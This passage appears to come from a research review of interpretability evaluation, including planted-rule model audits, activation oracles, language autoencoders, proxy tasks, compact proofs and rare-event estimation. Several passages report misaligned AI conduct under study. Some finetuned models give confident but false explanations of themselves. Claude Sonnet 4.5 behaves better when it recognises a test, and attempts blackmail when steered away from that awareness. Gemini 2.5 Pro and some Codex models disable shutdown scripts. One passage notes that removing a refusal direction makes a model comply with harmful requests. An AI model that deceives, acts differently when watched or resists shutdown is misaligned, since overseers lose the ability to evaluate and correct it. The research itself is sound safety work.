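AuditBench's agents could ask as many questions as their budget allowed, and the model's answers sometimes revealed the planted behaviour. This makes it hard to tell what a white-box tool contributes. If steering leads a model to describe the behaviour, the investigator learns about it from the model's output, which a well-chosen prompt might also have produced. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They trained 720 models in order to remove it.

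Each model is a copy of Gemma 2 2B, finetuned to answer yes or no by a secret rule. The input describes a case in ten labelled fields. For a car, these include brand, colour, condition and price, and the yes or no answer is whether to buy it. The rule is a decision tree that depends on between one and four of the fields. A rule with two fields might be to buy a new car if it costs less than $60,000 and a used one if it costs less than $20,000. A third of the models learned to follow their answer with a true explanation naming the fields in their rule, a third learned to add a confident but false one naming only irrelevant fields, and the rest learned only to answer. There were 20 models for every combination of three scenarios, four tree sizes and three explanation types (true, false or none).

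The investigator, GPT-5.1, receives the model's answers to ten random cases, plus the output of at most one tool on the same cases. It writes a rule, which GPT-4.1 applies to 90 other cases. Only the tool output varies, so differences in accuracy come from the extra information and how well GPT-5.1 uses it.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what a white-box tool can add:

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

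D is the set of questions and answers the investigator has seen, V is the model's explanation of itself, and W is the tool's output. X is a new case and Y is the model's answer to it. A is the best accuracy any predictor can achieve using the information in brackets. I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. If a truthful explanation has revealed the rule, I is zero and no tool can improve the predictions, however accurately it describes the model. If I is 0.005 (in natural-log units), the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points.

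The limit applies to perfect predictors. A real investigator may miss something in the ten examples, and a tool that merely makes it easier to notice can then raise accuracy without supplying anything new. One of Pando's baselines helps to check for this. It uses no tool and no language model, but generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a vote. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

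| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP (a modified gradient) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

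A truthful explanation from the model helped more than any white-box tool. When the model gave no explanation or a misleading one, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, while SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which maps how parts of the network influence one another) added no reliable improvement. Most of these averages have a margin of about two points either way.

The vote among trees did nearly as well as the gradient methods, so part of their gain was available from the ten examples alone, although the vote has the advantage of knowing that the rule is a tree. The vote was clearly worse than RelP at identifying which fields matter. For models without explanations, the F1 score for naming the right fields was 78% with RelP, 68% with the vote and 62% with no extra information. RelP therefore seems to give investigators information they were not getting from the examples.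 This improves the accuracies only slightly because investigators must also work out the thresholds, such as $60,000, which are hard to infer from ten cases.

### Fields that matter and fields that are only mentioned

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues converted each tool's output into importance scores for five fields in 80 of the car-buying models. They then calculated how much of the variation in the scores was explained by which field was being scored, how much more by the field's value, and how much more by whether the model's rule used the field.

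Suppose a tool always gives "brand" a high score and "colour" a low one, both in models that decide by brand and in models that ignore it. Then the identity of the field explains all the variation, and the scores reveal nothing about any particular model's rule. The logit lens came closest to this:

| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Further variation explained by whether the rule uses it |
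|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Most active SAE latents | 10% | 2% |
| SAE latents ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The model has to represent the brand to process the sentence, even if it doesn't use that information afterward. Most of the tools detected this representation. Gradients instead measure the effect of small changes to the field's words, which is much closer to what the investigator wants to know.

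The comparison somewhat disadvantages SAEs. A latent counted towards a field only if its written description mentioned the field, so relevant latents with poor descriptions were left out. The SAEs also came from the public Gemma Scope collection, trained on Gemma before anyone planted a rule in it. The task also suits gradient methods because it has a single yes-or-no answer to explain and a short list of candidate causes. AuditBench's behaviours have neither, and none of its tools was a gradient method.

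Zhong and colleagues also gave an AI agent about 25 hours to improve on these methods. In 78 experiments, it beat RelP's accuracy by one or two points, mostly through better prompts and formatting, and found no new source of information inside the models.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Activation oracles did better than SAEs in AuditBench. An oracle is a copy of the model under study, finetuned to take activations as input along with a question in ordinary language. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the experimenter writes a prompt with a placeholder token for each activation v, and adds v to the oracle's own activation h at that token, scaled to the same length:

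h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle trained on about a million examples whose answers were known from the text that produced the activations, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came next. In a harder test, twenty models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word was nowhere in the input, so the oracle couldn't succeed just by recovering the prompt's text. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier white-box method 52%. The oracle beat every earlier white-box method on three such tests, and at least matched the best black-box method on two of them.

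An oracle's plain answers are convenient but also risky. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answers come with no indication of their certainty. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle doesn't mention, so an investigator can't treat the omission as evidence that the concept is absent.

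Oracles need training examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement with the idea behind SAEs. One language model writes a description z of an activation h, another turns the description back into an activation R(z), and training reduces the error:

error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

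The description replaces the list of latents. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Agents investigating the model from the four-team contest found the cause of its misbehaviour more often with this tool than with the baseline tools. With it, they could also find the cause without the data used to train the model to misbehave, which earlier automated audits of the same model had relied on.

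The same tool helped with a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In these conversations, the tool's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. The team suspected bad training data, looked for it, and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. These prompts are good evidence for the hypothesis because they came from the training data, not from the tool.

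Individual sentences in the descriptions are much less trustworthy. They often contain false claims about the text, and this hardly improved with training. Reconstruction error should in principle expose false claims, since they shouldn't help to rebuild the activation. Deleting true claims did damage reconstruction more than deleting false ones on average, but the differences were too noisy to judge single claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a score based on reconstruction to compare true accounts of activations with alternatives. The true account scored higher essentially every time when the alternatives described other activations, but only 56% to 64% of the time when the alternative was the same account with one, two or four claims made false (chance is 50%). The falsified accounts identified their activation as well as the originals did (94.9%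 against 95.0%). An auditor may need to know whether a model realised that a statement was false, and this score hardly detects errors in that kind of detail.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces tests that resemble parts of an audit and have known answers. In one set, Qwen3-8B had to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text itself. The tool can therefore bring out information that a model has but doesn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the tool would have less to reveal in a stronger model on these tests.

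Scores on every test rose steeply over the first 100 steps of training. After that, some kept rising, but others levelled off or fell while reconstruction went on improving. So reconstruction is an imperfect proxy for usefulness here, as it was for SAEs. The two researchers also tried rewarding claims that a language model judged to be true. Doing this briefly at the end of training made descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague.

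An auditor often has a finetuned version of a familiar model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on the original model loses little explained variance when applied to lightly finetuned versions.

### The same behaviour, planted differently

AuditBench's results differed greatly between models trained on documents and models trained on conversations, possibly in part because some models showed their behaviour more strongly than others. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this. They planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted them until the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often.

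The tools' success still varied widely between training methods, and the method that made quirks easiest to find often differed from tool to tool. Retraining with the data in a different order changed little, so chance doesn't explain the differences. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the preference data from the model's original training, and usually produced some of the models whose quirks were hardest to find. Quirks learned from another model's answers were also hard to find. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. SAEs gave so little usable signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main comparison.

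Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of Pando's models and found that they had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and that their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. The researchers then planted the same rules with a gentler method, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The more general ability a model regained, the more the logit lens improved at revealing its rule. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results in Pando.

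More realistic models aren't always easier to interpret. The same researchers planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in medical models and had an agent audit 163 of them. A white-box tool revealed more about racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in models with better conversational ability. These are only correlations, and they differ from one bias to the next, so nobody can yet correct a contest's result for the way its models were made.

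### Behaviours that nobody planted

Narrow finetuning leaves readable traces even on unrelated text, which suggests that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An agent looked through models' answers to real users for anything unexpected, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

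Such experiments provide ground truth about what affects a behaviour, but not about the computation that produces it. The researchers turned them into claims that a given edit would change a given behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, either unaided or with up to five uses of an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE.

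None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after another AI agent had spent a night optimising the prompts and settings. So a lack of skill in the predictor probably doesn't explain the result, although the tools' outputs may have contained clues that none of the three predictors could use. The outputs improved some answers but misled the predictor about as often.

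Besides the origin of the behaviour, this contest also differs from an audit in what the predictor is told. The predictor already knows the behaviour and a suspected cause, and only has to judge whether the cause leads to the behaviour. The contest therefore doesn't measure whether a tool can suggest where to look, which is how SAEs helped in AuditBench and how the autoencoder helped with the Russian answers. The researchers also barred steering and other interventions, because these could have let the predictor come close to running the experiment itself. That left only tools that read activations. Their outputs nearly always mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but among the claims that were true, the autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

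## What should count as success: useful results, correct predictions or proofs? 2024–2026

By the end of 2025, interpretability researchers had tried dozens of scores without agreeing on which mattered. Some wanted methods to do something useful, others wanted explanations that predict what a model will do, and a smaller group wanted proofs or calculations based on the weights. People can check a result, a prediction or a proof directly, without a record of what the model computes internally. But a method might meet any of these standards and still be wrong about the model, more easily for some standards than for others.

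### A missing filter

Some researchers blame interpretability's false starts on the lack of a benchmark that measures whether somebody has understood a network. People who build image classifiers or coding models can work quickly, with weak statistics, because bad ideas score poorly on public benchmarks such as ImageNet, and this catches most of their mistakes. Interpretability researchers who work the same way can build on a mistaken result for years, as happened with some saliency maps, and others then have to spend time disproving it. Researchers who hold this view want their colleagues to ask, before they publish, how they might be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it.

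One reply is to build the missing benchmark from models whose algorithms are known. One of the creators of InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to follow known programs, made this case and thought that better versions of the idea could still lead to progress. But it is hard to make a model realistic and also know what algorithm it uses. If researchers train a model in the ordinary way, they can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected. They can instead force it to learn a particular algorithm, but then the training or the algorithm may not resemble anything in a real model.

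### Proxy tasks

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had given SAE research a lower priority that March announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would work on problems that affect whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, turns out well. Reverse-engineering whole networks, which still seemed far out of reach, was no longer its main aim.

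The team calls a project's larger goal its North Star. One such goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Nobody can measure progress directly, because those models don't exist yet. Researchers therefore choose a proxy task, such as suppressing the same behaviour in a current model. They judge a proxy by asking whether success on it would convince them they had made progress towards the larger goal. They then try the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering, and develop something more complicated only if those fail.

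The team gave this advice partly out of regret. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and thought in hindsight that it would have learned faster by testing them on tasks instead of improving reconstruction at a given sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but nobody could say what it meant to reduce the error without eliminating it, or how small the error needed to be. Tests of detection and unlearning gave disappointing results, but the team did learn something from them about what SAEs could do.

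### Steering a model that recognises tests

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a steering vector for test awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

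More realistic tests could also have addressed the problem, but they are hard to write, partly because the model can detect text written by a language model. The best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although a year earlier Google DeepMind would have expected them to make an abstract concept like this easier to steer.

The 8% figure has two possible explanations. The model may misbehave about that often when it doesn't suspect a test, or the vector may contain something related to misbehaviour that caused it. The DeepMind team doubted the second explanation but thought it important to check. Steering with equally strong vectors for unrelated concepts would help, since a similar rise in misbehaviour would suggest that the disturbance from steering was responsible. Checking that the model no longer mentions a possible test is not enough, because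 several vectors had that effect without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the misaligned behaviours that the successful vector made more common.

The result also depends on how researchers choose the vector. If they searched for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they would probably find one that itself causes the misbehaviour. They can reasonably optimise the vector to suppress awareness of tests, but they must measure the misalignment rate only after they have chosen it.

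### Proxies that drift from the goal

Once people optimise for a proxy task, it can stop measuring progress towards the larger goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a model that deceives more carefully. The team suggests continuing to look for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the proxy when necessary.

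The contest in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective was flawed because investigators could search a dataset that included some of the documents used to plant it. Those documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The DeepMind team still values the contest, but doubts that the same approach would work on a model whose hidden objective nobody had planted.

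A second objection is that people can succeed at a task without understanding the model. The DeepMind team largely accepts this. It describes the Sonnet result as an application of skills in working with model internals, and says that Lindsey's team had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening. The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* sees this as a problem, because if interpretability research has to beat black-box baselines on a task, the work that survives will be the work that beat them, which may not be the work that produced understanding.

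But a task can also test understanding. If refusal in a language model depends on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests, and researchers found that it does. The DeepMind team wants such checks to avoid terms that only make sense within interpretability. If a latent affects the output and has a description that mentions tests, the team considers that weak evidence. It finds the evidence stronger if a vector made from prompts about tests changes how often the model attempts blackmail, because that result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a latent. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the same change of direction, Neel Nanda says that an objective test helps researchers find out whether an insight is true, but that the test must also be connected to a larger goal for the insight to be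 useful.

### Curiosity

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment on Google DeepMind's post that planning for impact steers people away from important science. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. He later distinguished between engineering, which tries to make models safer by whatever works, and science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He also wanted people to be able to know that a method would work before relying on it, and thought that engineering without principles to establish this would need luck. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small practical steps, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from AI even if nobody solves the whole problem.

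The DeepMind team conceded that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much of it there should be. They wanted some of the field to continue with it, but expected too many people to choose it anyway because researchers enjoy it. They also admitted that it was hard to tell how many people were trying to reverse-engineer networks. They suggested that researchers following their curiosity pick a realistic setting, explore for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then look for an objective test of what they found.

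Lindsey's team works more loosely, exploring a question with whatever tools seem promising and using an objective task mainly as a final check. Its research on Sonnet began with curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. In a project on the "assistant" character that chatbots adopt, the researchers spent a month or two without a definite goal before noticing that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to that character. They then turned this into a task, which was to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks, but no less capable, by holding its activations high along that direction. Lindsey doubts that they would have found this by starting from a task. The DeepMind team replies that other researchers should be more careful, because Lindsey's group has excellent judgement and early access to new models, where there is almost always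 something interesting to find.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, gave a talk at the NeurIPS conference that became the blog post *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). He compares pragmatic interpretability to the work of the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, who by 1600 were grinding their glass into spectacles. A few years later, Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope, and Venice's senators doubled his salary because it could spot distant ships. Galileo had no practical reason to point it at the sky, but when he did, he found moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, since people now have a second example of intelligence to study and can take this one apart.

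A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to find evidence about whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the post. Galileo's claim was also easy to check, even though it had no practical use, because anyone with a good enough telescope could look for the moons. Claims in interpretability are often harder to check. The story is a good argument for asking questions without knowing how the answers will be used, but it doesn't help to decide which answers are right. The DeepMind team similarly says that people who care only about understanding networks still need objective tests of their ideas.

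### Explanations that make predictions

A correct explanation of a model should help people predict what it will do. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong, and reproducible if the same method finds the same mechanism in another run or on slightly different inputs. It is predictive if researchers can use it to identify inputs the model will fail on before anyone has seen those failures.

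Many language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored well on popular datasets, but could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. They had learned shortcuts that failed on other kinds of text. Researchers discovered this by building new test sets. An interpretability method that had found these shortcuts inside the models and predicted which sentences would make them fail would have earned a good deal of trust.

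Lee and colleagues also use an invented example to show how a wrong explanation can pass a weak test. A model translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish must choose a gender for the doctor, and it chooses the masculine. One neuron determines this choice. Suppose that all the doctors in the training text were men, and all the men were doctors. "Fires for doctors" and "fires for men" would then predict the neuron's activity equally well on any similar text. Under the first explanation, the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. Under the second, it expresses a gender it has already settled on. A sentence about a male teacher or a female doctor would separate the two explanations, but researchers would have to think of testing one.

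The same problem affects real features. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that researchers identified from a model's chat conversations, but which failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They list three common faults in claims about features: an intervention on the feature changes several behaviours at once, it has different effects on similar inputs, or other features affect the same behaviour just as well.

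Some explanations of a network predict the same output for every possible input. Méloux and colleagues' two procedures for XOR always give the same answer, so testing a network on more inputs can't show which one it follows. Telling them apart requires predicting the effects of changing the network's internal values, and many candidate explanations remained in their experiment even after such tests.

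Researchers can also make correct predictions about a model without examining its internals. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. In this test, the model solved maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining any activations, and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. That explanation predicted that the model would comply if the prompt made clear which instruction took priority, and it always did. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so an explanation that correctly predicts one model's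 behaviour may fail for another.

### Predict, identify, repair, agree

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, turn the usefulness of explanations to people into four tests:

- Prediction: people read an explanation and forecast what the model will do on new inputs.
- Identification: people see the model's mistakes and look for their cause. The experimenter measures how often they are right and how long they take.
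- Repair: people propose a fix based on the explanation, and the experimenter counts how many fixes work.
- Agreement: several people interpret or write an explanation independently, and the experimenter compares their answers.

The score for the first test is

utility = share of correct forecasts with the explanation − share of correct forecasts without it

If people correctly predict 70 of a model's 100 answers on their own and 82 with the explanation, the explanation's utility is 0.12. This score depends heavily on the inputs. If the model refuses 90 of the 100 requests, anyone who always guesses "refuse" gets 90% right, so an explanation can add at most 0.10. Pando ran a similar test with a language model in place of people and found that most white-box tools added little or nothing.

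Repair is a weaker test of whether an explanation is correct, because a fix can work for some other reason. Agreement is weaker still. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each label 90% of latents "about food", they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is only 0.5. Even a κ of 1 wouldn't show that their labels were right, since people can share a mistake. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, annotators usually agreed that there was a pattern even when the direction was random.

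The survey also proposes tests that don't involve people. One measures how specific an intervention is:

specificity = size of the effect on the target behaviour / total size of the effects on the target and control behaviours

Suppose removing some attention heads lowers a model's score by 0.6 on the target behaviour and by 0.1 on each of two other behaviours. Specificity, the target's share of the total drop, is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A researcher who didn't test the other two behaviours could report a specificity of 1. Barez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report results on every dimension of their framework, including failures, and to compare them with baselines such as removing random parts of the same size. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, that the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary, and that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but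 not to the doctors or lawyers who need it.

Another, more basic objection to prediction as a standard is that running the model already predicts its output perfectly. This is true for a single input, where an explanation adds nothing. Explanations become valuable when there are too many inputs to run, when the behaviour is very rare, or when people have to decide whether to use a model before they know what inputs it will get. Proofs and estimates address these cases more directly.

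### Short proofs

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed judging an explanation by how much it helps prove a property of a model, such as a minimum accuracy. They worked with small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list.

Suppose the list contains four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Running the model on all 16,777,216 possible lists and counting the right answers would prove exactly how accurate it is, but this proof is very long and requires no understanding of the model. If somebody works out that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can check these two steps separately. It has to show that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly, and that the larger number gets more attention in each of about 2,000 pairs. This takes far less work than checking every list.

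A proof that avoids running the model on every list gives a weaker guarantee. The smaller numbers in a list still get some attention, which disturbs the output slightly, and whoever writes the proof has to assume that these disturbances combine in the worst possible way. Any list the model might get wrong under that assumption counts as a failure, even if the model gets it right. A model that is correct 99.9% of the time might therefore have a proven accuracy of only 90%.

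Gross and colleagues compared proofs on length and tightness, meaning how close the proven accuracy is to the model's actual accuracy. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and that explanations more faithful to the mechanism gave tighter bounds.

This measure needs no answer key for the model's internals, because anyone can check each step of the proof against the weights, and the task itself defines the right answers. It is also hard for a wrong explanation to score well, because if it is false in a way that matters, the steps that depend on it will fail. It is more likely that a broadly correct explanation will get a poor score. Such an explanation can leave out many small irregularities in the weights. The proof must make a worst-case allowance for each one, and these allowances build up from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues identified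 this as a key obstacle. Another obstacle is that a chatbot's task has no formal definition like "the largest number in the list", so it isn't clear what a proof of its honesty would have to prove.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, asks for accurate estimates instead of guarantees. For example, a developer might want to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. The usual method is sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and counting how often it happens, but a sufficiently rare event will never appear in the sample.

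Knowing how a system works can make it easier to estimate the probability of a rare event. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an alarm that goes off only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If someone can work out from the system's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by waiting for alarms would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million.

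The organisation conjectures that an explanation can always make up for the lack of samples, which it calls the matching sampling principle. For any network, there should be an explanation roughly no longer than the network's own list of parameters. Given this explanation and the time it would take to run the network N times, an algorithm should be able to estimate the average output with

squared error ≤ variance of the output / N

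The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging N random runs. The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. This condition has no formal definition yet. As an example, suppose a network takes n binary digits and outputs 0 or 1, and a rough calculation from its structure suggests that the average output is 0. The algorithm then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would now give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would answer 100/2ⁿ, counting only the 1s already observed, unless the explanation of the network gave a reason to expect the same output from other inputs.

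The principle as first stated allowed the explanation to simply contain the answer. The Alignment Research Center fixed this by requiring good estimates for a whole family of related questions, chosen at random. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers if there are too many of them, so it has to contain information that helps with all the questions. But the error is averaged over the questions, so the algorithm could still be badly wrong about a few.

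Unlike in almost all other interpretability research, the explanations don't have to make sense to people. The organisation expects real networks to contain structures too complicated for anyone to follow, so a computer program would read the explanation, which might be as large as the network. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the organisation's research, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that is connected to practical value.

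### Networks with random weights

The first detailed results came in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. MLPs are simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a function such as ReLU.

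For a single neuron, a short calculation is enough. Suppose it computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum inside the brackets then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the average output is

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

This uses only the weights. Averaging 100 random runs would typically leave an error of about 0.29, and reducing the error to 0.03 would take 10,000 runs.

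Later layers are harder because their inputs are neither independent nor normally distributed. Wu and colleagues describe the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. Including higher orders usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

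To measure the errors, the researchers estimated the correct averages by running the networks on about 17 billion random inputs, far more than any of the methods' compute limits allowed. The test needs no ground truth about the networks' internals because the averages are properties of their outputs, and anyone can estimate them by running the networks on enough inputs.

In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of Wu and colleagues' method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed depth, a wide enough network and a small enough error, their method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers only polynomial activation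 functions, so it doesn't apply to ReLU. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations instead of seconds, and the current software spends most of its running time on steps that involve little arithmetic.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. The researchers changed the last step so that the network output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many random runs would almost always produce no 1s, so sampling would estimate the probability as zero.

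### From random networks to trained ones

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so these results are a long way from explaining a language model. The method works because the higher cumulants of a wide random network are small enough to ignore, but training can make them too large to ignore. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. They expect an algorithm for trained networks will also need a record of the training, to separate what the network learned from what is still random.

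Progress on trained networks has been slow. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

The organisation has since turned the problem for random networks into a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. Competitors receive a network's weights and a computing budget, and have to estimate the average activation of every neuron. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, they may use sampling, analysis of the weights, or both. The contest is easy to judge, but an entry could win through more efficient sampling without explaining anything about the network.

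The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual aim as estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure from the model itself, and then training the model to reduce that estimate. This could prevent failures that never appear in any sample. However, training could lower the estimate either by making the model safer or by finding weights for which the estimate is wrong.

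### The measures compared

| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a known answer | A planted program or behaviour | Whether the method works on ordinary models | Tune the method to the way the answer was planted |
| Proxy task | A task on current models, a link to a larger goal, and simple baselines | Whether the method is right about the model | Exploit quirks of the task, such as giveaway documents |
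| Predicting behaviour | New inputs, and forecasts made without the explanation | Differences between mechanisms that give the same outputs | Choose inputs on which a wrong explanation happens to work |
| Predicting the effects of interventions | Access to the internals, and control behaviours | Other explanations that predict the same effects | Choose a favourable ablation, or leave out controls |
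| Repairing mistakes | Known mistakes, and a way to check the repair | Why the repair worked | Fix only the cases in the test |
| Agreement between people | Several independent readers | Whether the shared reading is true | Write explanations too vague to disagree about |
| Compact proof | The weights, and a formal definition of a right answer | Good explanations that leave many small errors | Report only length or only tightness |
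| Estimation against sampling | The weights, a formal description of the inputs, and a computing budget | Large errors on a few questions, and whether people understand the model | Put the answers in the explanation, or use sampling |
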